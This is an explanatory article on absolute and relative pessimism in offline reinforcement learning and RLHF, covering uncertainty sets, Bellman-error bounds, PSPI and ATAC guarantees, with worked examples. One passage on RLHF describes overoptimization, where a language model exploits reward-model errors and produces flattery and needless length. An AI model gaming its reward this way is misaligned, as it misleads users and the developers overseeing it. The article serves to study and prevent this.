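# Relative versus absolute pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and RLHF

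## What are the two kinds of pessimism, and why is either needed?

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn to make good decisions using only a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. Several accounts of how the world works will usually fit that record, and they differ on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Pessimism means planning for the worst of those accounts, and it comes in two forms. Absolute pessimism chooses the course of action with the highest worst-case result. Relative pessimism chooses the course of action with the highest worst-case improvement over an existing one, such as the treatment rules a hospital follows today. The two can recommend different things from the same data. The same choice arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's judgements of the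 models' answers.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called the learner meets a situation (a state), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves on to another state, over and over. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, measure a policy by the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. This quantity is the policy's value:

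J(π) = the expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

Reinforcement learning's best-known successes came from learners that practised in games and simulators, where a bad move does no harm. As Jiang and Xie point out, patients, students and customers are harder to simulate, and a learner that experiments on them can harm them. Offline learning instead uses logs of past decisions. Each entry records a state, the action someone took in it, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy, μ.

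How much we can learn from a log about a policy other than the behaviour policy, which collected the data, depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that the other policy would meet. A simple measure is the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. It equals 1 for the behaviour policy. A coefficient of 50 means that some pair is 50 times as frequent under the policy as in the data, and the coefficient is infinite if the policy relies on an action the behaviour policy never takes.

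Poor coverage is dangerous because a learner can overestimate the value of actions it has no evidence about. Researchers at Microsoft illustrate this with an imaginary dataset of how doctors treated patients over fifty years. No doctor in the dataset ever amputated a limb to treat pneumonia, so the data can't rule out that amputation cures pneumonia. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on those records might recommend amputation.

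### Why the best estimate is a poor guide

In some problems, the obvious approach of estimating every policy's value from the data and picking the highest estimate fails almost every time. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes an example with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of either 0 or 1. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the other 999 does so with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

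Among the 999 actions tried only once, about ten will return 1 by luck and so have a perfect average. The chance that none do is about 4 in 100,000. The first action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so its average will be lower, near 0.99. The learner therefore picks one of the lucky actions and earns 0.01 on average. More trials of the first action would not help.

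Buckman and colleagues trace the failure to an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Write Ĵ(π) for the estimated value of a policy and π̂ for the policy with the highest estimate. For any policy π one cares to compare with,

J(best) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(best) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The inequality holds because Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π). We can choose π to make the first two brackets as small as possible, so they are small if there is at least one good policy whose value is not badly underestimated from the data. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen policy's value, and it is guaranteed to be small only if the data rule out a large overestimate for every candidate policy. In the example, taking π to be the first action makes the first bracket zero and the second nearly zero. The last is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which accounts for the whole loss.

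Buckman and colleagues defend the example with one state and a thousand actions by arguing that choosing an action there resembles choosing a whole policy in a larger problem, where the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion deterministic policies (4²⁰), and most logs come from a handful of similar ones. Pessimism is a remedy for this partial coverage, and they concede that it is not always needed. In earlier experiments on Atari video games, learners without any pessimism did well when the dataset was extremely large and diverse, but collapsed on smaller or less varied ones.

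The pessimistic correction must also be larger where data are sparse. Subtracting the same large number from every estimate makes them all conservative but leaves their ranking unchanged.

### The uncertainty set

One way to make such a correction is to keep every model of the world that fits the data reasonably well, instead of only the one that fits best. This set of models is the uncertainty set, which many papers call a version space or a confidence set.

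Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such a set from models. A model M gives a reward for every action in every state and a probability for every next state, so it also implies a value J_M(π) for every policy: the value π would have if M were true. Each model gets a misfit score, which is higher the less probable M makes the recorded transitions and the further its rewards lie from the recorded ones. The uncertainty set then contains every model in the class under consideration whose misfit exceeds the lowest misfit by no more than a number α:

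misfit(M) − lowest misfit ≤ α.

When the radius α is 0, only the best-fitting models remain in the set. A larger radius makes the set more likely to contain the true model, but it also adds models with worse outcomes to plan for. No radius can include the true model if it is outside the model class, so the theory assumes that it is inside, which is called realizability.

A set can also consist of critics instead of models. A critic is a learned function that estimates the long-run value of taking an action in a state. The test of fit for a critic is its Bellman error, the amount by which its estimate differs from the reward received plus its own estimate at the next step. In RLHF, the members of the set are reward functions.

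Whatever the set's members are, they agree where data are plentiful and can disagree widely where data are missing. In the pneumonia case, the set includes a world where amputation cures the disease and another where it does not, so a policy judged by its worst world gets no credit for the cure. In the 1,000-action case, the set amounts to an interval for each action. Suppose we compute the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can differ from the true value, and allow each lower end at most a one-in-a-million chance of being too high. The lower end is then about 0.96 for the first action. For an action with a single trial, the bound is so loose that the lower end is 0, the lowest possible reward. Choosing the action with the highest lower end therefore finds the right one.

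### Learning from comparisons

RLHF typically starts from a language model that already follows instructions. For a prompt x, the model writes two responses, a and b, and a person says which is better. The usual assumption about these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

probability that the person prefers a to b = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

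The function r is a reward that nobody observes directly. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is three units higher wins about 95%. Developers fit a reward model by searching for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, then train the language model to produce responses that this r scores highly.

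All the terms of offline learning carry over to RLHF. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The dataset is a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses from a behaviour policy, such as the fine-tuned starting model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. RLHF is simpler in one way, because the language model's text completely determines the next state, leaving only the reward uncertain, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) observes.

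The same failure occurs in RLHF. Training pushes the policy towards responses unlike those people compared, where no data corrects the reward model's errors, and the model's scores then rise while real quality does not. This is called overoptimization, and its common symptoms include flattery and needless length. Hahami and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a stronger reward model to stand in for human judgement and found that its scores diverged from those of the weaker model used in training.

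The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which serves as the reference policy π_ref. Training maximises

average reward r(x,a) − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient τ sets the weight of the penalty.

Jiang and Xie consider this penalty a very weak constraint, because a logarithm stays modest even when the ratio inside it is enormous. Suppose the starting model writes a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it one unit above everything else. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales. With τ = 0.05, the extra factor for the bad response is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the trained policy produces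 it 99.8% of the time. The penalty grows with distance from the starting model whether or not the comparisons support the move.

An uncertainty set addresses the second issue. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) fits a reward model to comparisons, draws a confidence region around its parameters and optimises the worst-case reward within it. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses a set of plausible reward functions, but selects the one that minimises the policy's lead over a reference policy, which is the language model from the previous round of training.

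### The two objectives

With the uncertainty set in place, each kind of pessimism takes one line.

Absolute pessimism: max over π of min over M of J_M(π)

Relative pessimism: max over π of min over M of [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)]

Both kinds of pessimism score each candidate policy π by its worst case over an uncertainty set, then choose the policy with the highest score. Under absolute pessimism, the worst case is the member M of the set in which π has the lowest return, J_M(π), and that return is the score. Relative pessimism instead scores π by its return minus the reference policy's, using the member in which this difference is lowest, even if both policies earn a great deal there. In RLHF, M is a reward function, and J_M(π) is the average reward it gives to the policy's responses.

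The relative objective evaluates both π and the reference policy under the same M, and this is the only reason its answer can differ from the absolute objective's. If π were evaluated in its own worst world and the reference in a world chosen independently of π, the subtracted term would be the same for every candidate. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking, so both objectives would choose the same policy. When M is shared, any effect that a hypothetical world has equally on both policies cancels.

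The names come from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Its algorithm trains a policy against a critic and uses the behaviour policy as its reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow any reference, because organisations that might adopt a learned policy usually have an existing policy in use, such as an engineered driving rule or a diagnostic heuristic. That policy need not be the one that collected the data. In many of these settings, a replacement that does worse than the existing policy would be unacceptable.

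If the data left only one possible model M, J_M(π_ref) would be a fixed number, and both objectives would select the same policy. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the two objectives differ only under partial coverage, and that the policy with the best worst-case value may then do worse than the baseline it was meant to replace.

### Three options and two worlds

For example, a firm delivers parcels by a route that crosses a bridge. This route is the reference. Option B keeps the route but improves the order of stops. Option C takes a longer route that avoids the bridge. The firm's data are consistent with two scenarios, M1 and M2. The bridge is clear in M1 and badly congested in M2. M1 is true, but the firm cannot know this.

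| Option | Value in M1 (the truth) | Value in M2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Absolute pessimism picks C, because C is the only option that earns at least 4 in both scenarios. In the real world C earns 4, half the 8 that the firm was making before it learned anything. Relative pessimism picks B, because B beats the reference by 1 in both scenarios, while C trails it by 4 in M1. B's lead is the same in both scenarios because the bridge affects B and the reference alike. In the real world B earns 9.

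The table also confirms the point about sharing M. Suppose each option's score were its value in its own worst scenario minus the reference's best value, 8. The reference would score −6, B −5 and C −4, so C would win as before.

Mixing the options at random does not change either answer. In M2, every mixture except pure C earns less than 4, so C still has the best worst case. In M1, every mixture except pure B improves on the reference by less than 1, so B still has the best worst-case improvement.

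Absolute pessimism worked as intended here, guaranteeing a value of at least 4 in either scenario and delivering it. If M2 had been true, C would have been the better choice, with a value of 4 against 3 for B. Relative pessimism guaranteed a lead of at least 1 over current practice, and in M2 it would have met that guarantee with a value of only 3. The firm has to decide which guarantee it wants. The radius also matters, since a smaller one might have excluded M2 and made B the choice under both objectives.

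If the learner is allowed to choose the reference policy, the maximum of the relative objective is never below zero, because the reference scores J_M(π_ref) − J_M(π_ref) = 0 in every model M. If the true model is also in the uncertainty set, the chosen policy's real improvement is at least as large as its worst-case improvement, so it can't be negative either. To score above zero, a policy must beat the reference in every model in the set. B does so in both scenarios, while C does so only if the bridge is congested.

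## What does maximising worst-case value guarantee?

Absolute pessimism provably selects a policy that performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, provided that the uncertainty set contains the truth and is not much larger than necessary. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version of the proof for critics.

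For each policy π in a class of candidates, their method keeps the critics that fit the data. The score of π is the lowest value that any of them predicts for it at the start state s₀, and the learned policy π̂ has the highest score:

π̂ = the policy π that maximises [min over f in F(π, ε) of f(s₀, π)]

Here f(s₀, π) is critic f's prediction at the start state, averaged over the actions π might take there. The uncertainty set F(π, ε) contains all critics in a class F whose Bellman error for π, measured on the data, is at most the radius ε. Each policy needs its own set because a critic estimates the long-run value of following one particular policy.

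### Measuring the Bellman error

The obvious measure is the average squared gap between each estimate and its target, the reward plus the discounted next estimate:

L(f, f) = average over the data of [f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π)]²

This measure counts randomness in the transitions as error. Suppose the first action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to state A, where the reward is 0, or state B, where it is 10, and then the process ends. With γ = 0.9, the correct critic assigns 4.5 to the start, 0 to A and 10 to B. Its target at the start is 0 on half the runs and 9 on the others, so its squared gap is 4.5² = 20.25 on every run. A wrong critic that assigns 4.5, 2 and 8 has targets of 1.8 and 7.2 at the start, which are closer together. Its squared gaps are 7.29 at the start and 4 at A or B, or 11.29 in total. The wrong critic therefore has the lower measured error, and more data would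 not change that.

The remedy, which Jiang and Xie trace to work by Antos and colleagues in 2008, is to subtract the part of the gap that no prediction could remove:

E(f) = L(f, f) − min over g in F of L(g, f)

L(g, f) is the average squared gap between g's estimates and f's targets. For the correct critic, the lowest L(g, f) any g can reach is 20.25, and f itself reaches it, so E(f) is 0. For the wrong critic, the lowest is 7.29, and f's own loss is 4 higher per run, so E(f) is 4 per run, which equals the critic's squared error at A or B.

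The subtraction works only if the class F contains a good predictor of every critic's targets, an assumption called completeness. Adding critics to a class can break this assumption, because each new critic brings new targets to predict.

### Why only the comparator's uncertainty matters

Pick any policy π as a comparator, meaning a policy whose value we would like π̂ to match. Let low(π) and high(π) be the lowest and highest values that the critics in π's set predict at the start. If every policy's set contains its true critic, then low(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ high(π) for every policy, and

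J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ high(π) − low(π̂) ≤ high(π) − low(π).

The left-hand inequality holds because it replaces J(π) with an upper bound and J(π̂) with a lower bound. The right-hand one holds because π̂ has the highest score of any candidate, so low(π̂) is at least low(π). The loss against the comparator is therefore at most the width of the comparator's own range.

No other policy's width appears in the bound, so even a million poorly understood candidates don't loosen it. The overestimate that caused the whole loss in the 1,000-action example can't occur here, because low(π̂) never exceeds J(π̂).

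The parcel firm's existing route had a range of 2 to 8, a width of 6. The firm lost 4 by switching to option C, which is within the bound. The guarantee was too loose to rule out doing worse than the existing route.

### From good fit to accurate values

A critic can fit the data closely and still misjudge a policy that goes elsewhere. To see how the two are related, follow π from the start and add up the critic's discounted gaps, writing fₜ for its estimate at step t:

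[f₀ − r₀ − γf₁] + γ[f₁ − r₁ − γf₂] + γ²[f₂ − r₂ − γf₃] + … = f₀ − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Every estimate after f₀ cancels, so the critic's average overestimate of J(π) equals its average Bellman error over the states and actions visited under π, divided by 1 − γ.

The data limit the Bellman error only where there are records. To bound it where π goes, Xie and colleagues use a coverage coefficient that compares Bellman errors instead of frequencies:

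C(π) = max over f in F of [mean squared Bellman error of f where π goes] ÷ [mean squared Bellman error of f in the data]

This coefficient is never larger than the ratio of frequencies, and it can be far smaller. A state that never occurs in the data need not make the coefficient large if every critic that is wrong there is also wrong somewhere in the data. If C(π) = 4, γ = 0.9 and the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is 0.01, a critic's estimate of J(π) is off by at most √4 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2.

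### The main theorem

The theorem uses a specific radius, large enough to keep a good critic for every policy with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_r = 139 V² log(|F||Π|/δ) / n + 39 ε_F

V is the largest possible value, n is the number of records, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of critics and candidate policies. ε_F measures how far the class F falls short of realizability, and is 0 if F contains every policy's true critic. The constants are cautious enough that, with V = 1, a million critics, a million policies and δ = 5%, ε_r stays above 1 until n reaches about 4,260. No critic's measured error can exceed 1 here, so with fewer records the set would exclude no critics.

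At this radius, the loss J(π) − J(π̂) against any comparator π is at most the sum of two parts. For any threshold C₂ of at least 1, they are:

- **On-support error:** a constant × V√C₂/(1 − γ) × √(log(|F||Π|/δ)/n), plus a term for imperfect realizability and completeness.
- **Off-support error:** 1/(1 − γ) × the sum of [Δf(s,a) − γ × the average Δf at the next step], weighted by how often π meets (s,a) beyond what the covered distribution ν accounts for.

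The covered distribution ν can be any distribution over states and actions whose coverage coefficient, defined the same way as for π, is at most C₂. The bound uses whichever ν makes the off-support error smallest. Δf is the difference between the critics that give π its highest and lowest values.

The on-support error falls as n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. The off-support error comes from behaviour the data barely cover, and more data of the same kind may not reduce it. It disappears if C(π) is at most C₂, or if the two extreme critics agree. A higher C₂ moves more of π's behaviour into the on-support part but multiplies that part by a larger √C₂. The threshold C₂ appears only in the proof, so the bound holds for the best choice of C₂ and the user never has to set it. Several earlier methods built such a threshold into the algorithm.

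If the data cover an optimal policy, the learned policy is therefore close to optimal. Older analyses required the data to cover every candidate policy, which can be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and under any dataset at least one of them has a frequency ratio of a million or more. They also show that completeness is necessary only for the comparator. For the other candidates, F only needs to contain their true critics.

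*OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from preferences and a fixed dataset, still uses the method as its backbone algorithm.

### Penalties at every state

An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the estimate for each state and action separately. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses such a method for problems with a fixed number of steps. The method works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates every action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts the penalty Γ(s,a), and picks the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's value in the calculation for the step before.

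If, with high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every state, action and step at once, then the loss against the optimal policy is at most twice the total penalty that the optimal policy would accumulate. This guarantee, too, depends on how well the data cover one good policy. In linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on theirs by more than factors of d and the number of steps.

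Penalties have also become sharper. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews one for problems with few enough states to list. This penalty depends on the variance of an action's outcomes, so it is smaller for actions with predictable outcomes.

Separate penalties are still more conservative than a single minimum at the start state, because they combine the worst cases from everywhere, even if no single critic that fits the data is that low everywhere. Suppose the parcel firm has only sent out mixed loads, half northern parcels and half southern, and has earned 5 per load. Earnings lie between 0 and 10 and are linear in the two shares. A purely northern load and a purely southern load must then earn 10 in total, but the split is unknown. Consider a policy that sends out one or the other with equal probability. Either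 load alone might earn 0, so separate penalties give the policy a score of 0. In every critic that fits the data, the two loads' earnings add up to 10, so the lowest prediction at the start is 5, which is also the true value.

Jiang and Xie describe the same difference in terms of coverage. With linear critics, taking a minimum at the start state requires data that cover the comparator's average features, while using separate penalties requires data in every direction in which those features vary. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' bound requires about d times fewer records than Jin and colleagues' bound for the same accuracy, although Jin and colleagues note that splitting the data can reduce their bound's dependence on d.

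### Sets of models

The argument about the comparator's range also works when the uncertainty set contains models. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) find the transition model that makes the data most probable and keep every model whose predictions are close to that model's on the recorded state-action pairs. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models they kept.

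Their bound also falls as n^(−1/2), but it requires only that the model class contain the true model, not completeness. The bound also does not depend on the number of candidate policies, because the same set of models is used for all of them. The comparator can even be a policy that bases its actions on the full history. However, the class must contain the true transition probabilities, which researchers usually regard as a stronger requirement than containing the true critics.

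### A version that computers can run

The constrained method is impractical because the learner would have to score every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI). It begins with a policy π₁ that picks actions uniformly at random, and repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. Find the critic fₜ that minimises f(s₀, πₜ) + β × E(f), where E(f) is the measured Bellman error for πₜ.
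2. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηfₜ(s,a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The final policy picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The consistency weight β replaces the radius. With a larger β, a critic has to fit the data better to be the minimiser.

The steps are small because each critic depends on the current policy, so the learner can't compute the best response in advance. Averaged over the sequence of critics, the policies perform nearly as well as any fixed comparator, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√T.

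More rounds also increase a second error, of order (T/n)^(1/3), because the number of policies the algorithm could produce grows exponentially with T and the measured Bellman errors must be accurate for all of them. The two errors balance when T is about n^(2/5), giving an overall rate of n^(−1/5). With linear critics, the set of possible policies hardly grows with T, and the rate improves to n^(−1/3).

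| Version | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| PSPI, linear critics | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| PSPI, general critics | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

Xie and colleagues call their count of possible policies conservative, so the slow general rate may be partly due to the proof. Finding fₜ is a minimax problem because E(f) contains a subtracted minimum, and with neural networks this is hard to tune. Jiang and Xie point out that the deep-learning version that Cheng and colleagues tested uses ordinary step-by-step updates instead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

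PSPI's original bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so it does not apply to continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) replaces that logarithm with the KL divergence between the comparator policy and the starting policy, which is finite for many continuous policies.

Li and colleagues also prove a negative result about policies with their own parameters, such as a neural network separate from the critic. PSPI adjusts each state independently, but states in a network share parameters, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. The right compromise depends on how often the comparator visits each state, which the learner doesn't know. They construct two one-step problems and show that any update rule based only on the data distribution fails by a constant amount in at least one of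 them, even with unlimited data and exact critics. They recover a guarantee by assuming, roughly, that changes to the policy's parameters can reproduce the critic's differences between actions.

### Does the learned policy beat the behaviour policy?

The behaviour policy μ has a coverage coefficient of at most 1 in the data it collected, so it is always a well-covered comparator. If it is among the candidates and the class of critics is adequate, a corollary of the main theorem gives

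J(μ) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant × V/(1 − γ) × √(log(|F||Π|/δ)/n).

The learned policy may do slightly worse than the behaviour policy, but the possible shortfall shrinks as the data grow.

This result holds at the radius ε_r but not at every radius. If the radius is too small, the set may exclude true critics. A policy's score can then exceed its value, and the learner can again choose an overestimated policy. If the radius is too large, the scores are still valid lower bounds, but the behaviour policy's range widens and its score drops.

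For example, suppose the behaviour policy always takes an action that earns 0.6 on average, and the only alternative is a contract that pays 0.5. The contract never appears in the data, but its terms are public, so every critic assigns it the same value. A critic's measured Bellman error on the recorded action is the squared difference between its value for that action and the recorded average. With a radius of 0.0025, the values in the set range from 0.55 to 0.65. The worst case is above 0.5, so the learner keeps the action. With a radius of 0.04, they range from 0.4 to 0.8. The worst case is now below 0.5, so the learner switches to the contract and earns 0.1 less than the behaviour policy. More data will not prevent this loss while the radius stays at 0.04.

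The radius is hard to choose because the formula for ε_r includes ε_F, the approximation error of the critic class, and users generally don't know ε_F. They could try several radii and compare the resulting policies, but they would need to estimate those policies' values reliably from the same kind of fixed data.

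## How does the adversarially trained actor-critic secure an improvement over the data-collecting policy?

The adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores each candidate policy by a lower bound on how much it outperforms the behaviour policy μ. The behaviour policy itself scores zero, as the reference does in any relative objective, so the highest-scoring policy must score at least zero. With enough data and suitable classes of policies and critics, that policy therefore performs no worse than μ for any consistency weight β, although a bad choice of β can prevent an improvement.

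### Comparing two policies with one critic

Relative pessimism requires evaluating the learned policy π and the data-collecting policy μ in the same hypothetical environment. A model of the environment gives both values, but a critic for π does not directly give the value of μ.

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gets round this. Let Q^π be the true critic for π, so that Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The lemma is

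J(π) − J(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × average over the data of [Q^π(s,π) − Q^π(s,a)].

Here a is the recorded action, and Q^π(s,π) is the average of Q^π over the actions π might take in s.

To prove it, let H(t) be the value of following μ for t steps and π from then on. H(0) is J(π), and H(t) approaches J(μ) as t grows. Following μ for t steps and following it for t + 1 steps differ only in which policy picks the action at step t, so

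H(t) − H(t+1) = γᵗ × average of [Q^π(s,π) − Q^π(s,a)] over the states and actions μ meets at step t.

Adding these equations for all t cancels every intermediate H and leaves J(π) − J(μ) on the left. The analysis assumes that a share (1 − γ)γᵗ of the records comes from step t, so the sum on the right equals the average over the data divided by 1 − γ.

For example, suppose μ earns 1 at the start and moves to state A, where it earns 2 and the process ends. Policy π earns 0 at the start and moves to state B, where it earns 10. In state A, π would earn 4. With γ = 0.9, J(μ) is 2.8 and J(π) is 9. At the start, π's action is worth 9, while μ's action followed by π is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, a difference of 4.4. In state A the difference is 4 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 after discounting. The total is 6.2, which equals 9 − 2.8. The lemma averages only over the states μ visits, which are the start and state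 A. State B affects the total only through the value of π's first action, which the data may not reveal.

### The game

ATAC replaces the unknown Q^π with a critic f and measures the lead as

L_μ(π, f) = average over the data of [f(s,π) − f(s,a)].

L_μ differs from the squared loss L(g, f) of the previous section. By the lemma, L_μ(π, Q^π) = (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)), so with the true critic Q^π, L_μ is the difference in return between π and μ, scaled by 1 − γ.

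Cheng and colleagues set up the search as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds to the leader's choice. The leader is the policy, also called the actor, and the follower is the critic:

Critic: f^π = the f in F that minimises L_μ(π, f) + β × E(f)

Actor: π̂ = the π in Π that maximises L_μ(π, f^π)

F is the class of critics, Π is the class of candidate policies, and E(f) is the mean squared Bellman error of f for π on the data. The critic is trained to find long-run values under which π does badly compared with μ, with a penalty, weighted by β, for values that are inconsistent with the recorded rewards and transitions.

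The theoretical version of ATAC runs the same loop as PSPI, the absolute method from the previous section, but replaces the start-state value f(s₀, π) with L_μ(π, f). Later work applies this objective to language models. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) traces the objective it analyses to ATAC and credits Liu and colleagues with a 2024 version that adds a KL penalty.

### Why no β makes the policy worse than μ

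Suppose that the data are unlimited, that F contains the true critic of every candidate policy, and that μ is one of the candidates. For every candidate π and every β ≥ 0:

1. (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) = L_μ(π, Q^π), by the performance difference lemma.
2. L_μ(π, Q^π) = L_μ(π, Q^π) + β × E(Q^π), because the true critic has no Bellman error.
3. L_μ(π, Q^π) + β × E(Q^π) ≥ L_μ(π, f^π) + β × E(f^π), because f^π minimises this sum over F, and F contains Q^π.
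4. L_μ(π, f^π) + β × E(f^π) ≥ L_μ(π, f^π), because neither β nor a mean square can be negative.

The actor's score L_μ(π, f^π) is therefore never higher than the true scaled lead. For π = μ, the average of f(s,a) over recorded actions is the same as the average of f(s,μ), so the score is zero whatever f is. Since π̂ has the highest score of any candidate,

(1 − γ)(J(π̂) − J(μ)) ≥ L_μ(π̂, f^π̂) ≥ L_μ(μ, f^μ) = 0.

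The proof requires only that β be nonnegative. It does not require any assumption about coverage, or completeness, which is the assumption that F can predict every critic's targets.

Absolute pessimism also gives every policy a score no higher than its true value, for every β, and the proof is nearly the same. But it doesn't give μ a fixed score, so μ can score lower than a worse policy when the critics fit the data loosely. According to Microsoft's researchers, the result can be arbitrarily bad if β is poorly chosen.

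### The guarantee with finite data

With n records, both parts of the critic's objective contain sampling error. Let V be the largest possible value and let d stand for log(|F||Π|/δ), which measures the size of the two classes. The measured L_μ is off by about V√(d/n). The true critic's measured Bellman error is about V²d/n instead of zero, and the critic's objective multiplies it by β. The finite-data guarantee adds up these errors:

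J(μ) − J(π̄) ≤ a constant × [V√(d/n) + βV²d/n] / (1 − γ) + optimisation error.

As in PSPI, the learned policy π̄ mixes the policies from all rounds. The optimisation error is the average amount by which each round's policy falls short of μ under that round's critic, and it shrinks with more rounds.

The possible shortfall vanishes as the data grow, if β grows more slowly than n. For example, if V and d are both 1 and there are a million records, the first term in the brackets is 0.001. The second is 0.000001 at β = 1, 0.001 at β = 1,000 and 0.1 at β = 100,000. Any β from 0 to 1,000 therefore at most doubles the sampling error.

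Cheng and colleagues call this property robust policy improvement, to distinguish it from guarantees that hold only for a well-chosen setting. It also helps users tune β when some real-world testing is possible. They can start at β = 0 and raise it until performance drops, without deploying a policy much worse than the existing one.

### Why the critic's errors cancel

The guarantee holds even if the critics are poor, and a formula for the loss against an arbitrary comparator π explains why. Let πₜ and fₜ be the policy and critic in round t, and let δₜ(s,a) be fₜ's Bellman error for πₜ, with its sign. Then (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(πₜ)) is at most the sum of three parts:

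- the average of δₜ where μ goes, minus the average of δₜ where π goes
- the average of fₜ(s,π) − fₜ(s,πₜ) over the states π visits, which the actor's updates keep small when averaged over the rounds
- sampling error.

If the comparator is μ, the two averages of δₜ are equal and cancel, however large they are. In the previous section, a learner's loss against a comparator was at most the width of the comparator's range of possible values. Here the relevant range is that of the comparator's lead over μ, and its width is zero when the comparator is μ.

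For any other comparator, the critic's errors have to be small both in the data and where that policy goes, so coverage matters again.

### Competing with better policies

Doing no worse than μ would be a modest achievement, since copying μ does that. ATAC also competes with every policy the data cover well, if F satisfies completeness and β grows in proportion to n^(2/3). For any comparator π, with high probability,

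J(π) − J(π̄) ≤ a constant × V√C × d^(1/3) / ((1 − γ)n^(1/3)) + off-support error + optimisation error.

C and the off-support error have the same roles as the coverage threshold and off-support error in the previous section's theorem. Since n^(2/3) grows more slowly than n, the same β also gives the guarantee against μ.

The exponent comes from a trade-off in choosing β. The critic's Bellman penalty can be only as large as the reduction in L_μ that comes with it, which is at most about V, so its root-mean-square Bellman error can be as large as about √(V/β). Raising β reduces this error but increases the sampling term, βV²d/n. With V and d set to 1, the two terms balance at β = n^(2/3), where each is n^(−1/3). For a million records, this gives β = 10,000 and makes both terms 0.01.

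PSPI's general rate was slower, at n^(−1/5), but ATAC's bound assumes a policy class of fixed size, whereas PSPI's allows for a class that grows with the number of rounds. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees would be identical if ATAC's bound also allowed for this growth. They also say that a constrained version of ATAC would reach n^(−1/2) but would be hard to implement.

The cube-root rate is a real weakness of the penalised version. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem that satisfies all the assumptions but in which ATAC, with β of order n^(2/3), loses an amount of order n^(−1/3) with at least constant probability. They attribute this to the squared Bellman error. The formula for the loss contains only averages of signed errors, so errors of +0.1 and −0.1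 cancel, whereas their root mean square is 0.1.

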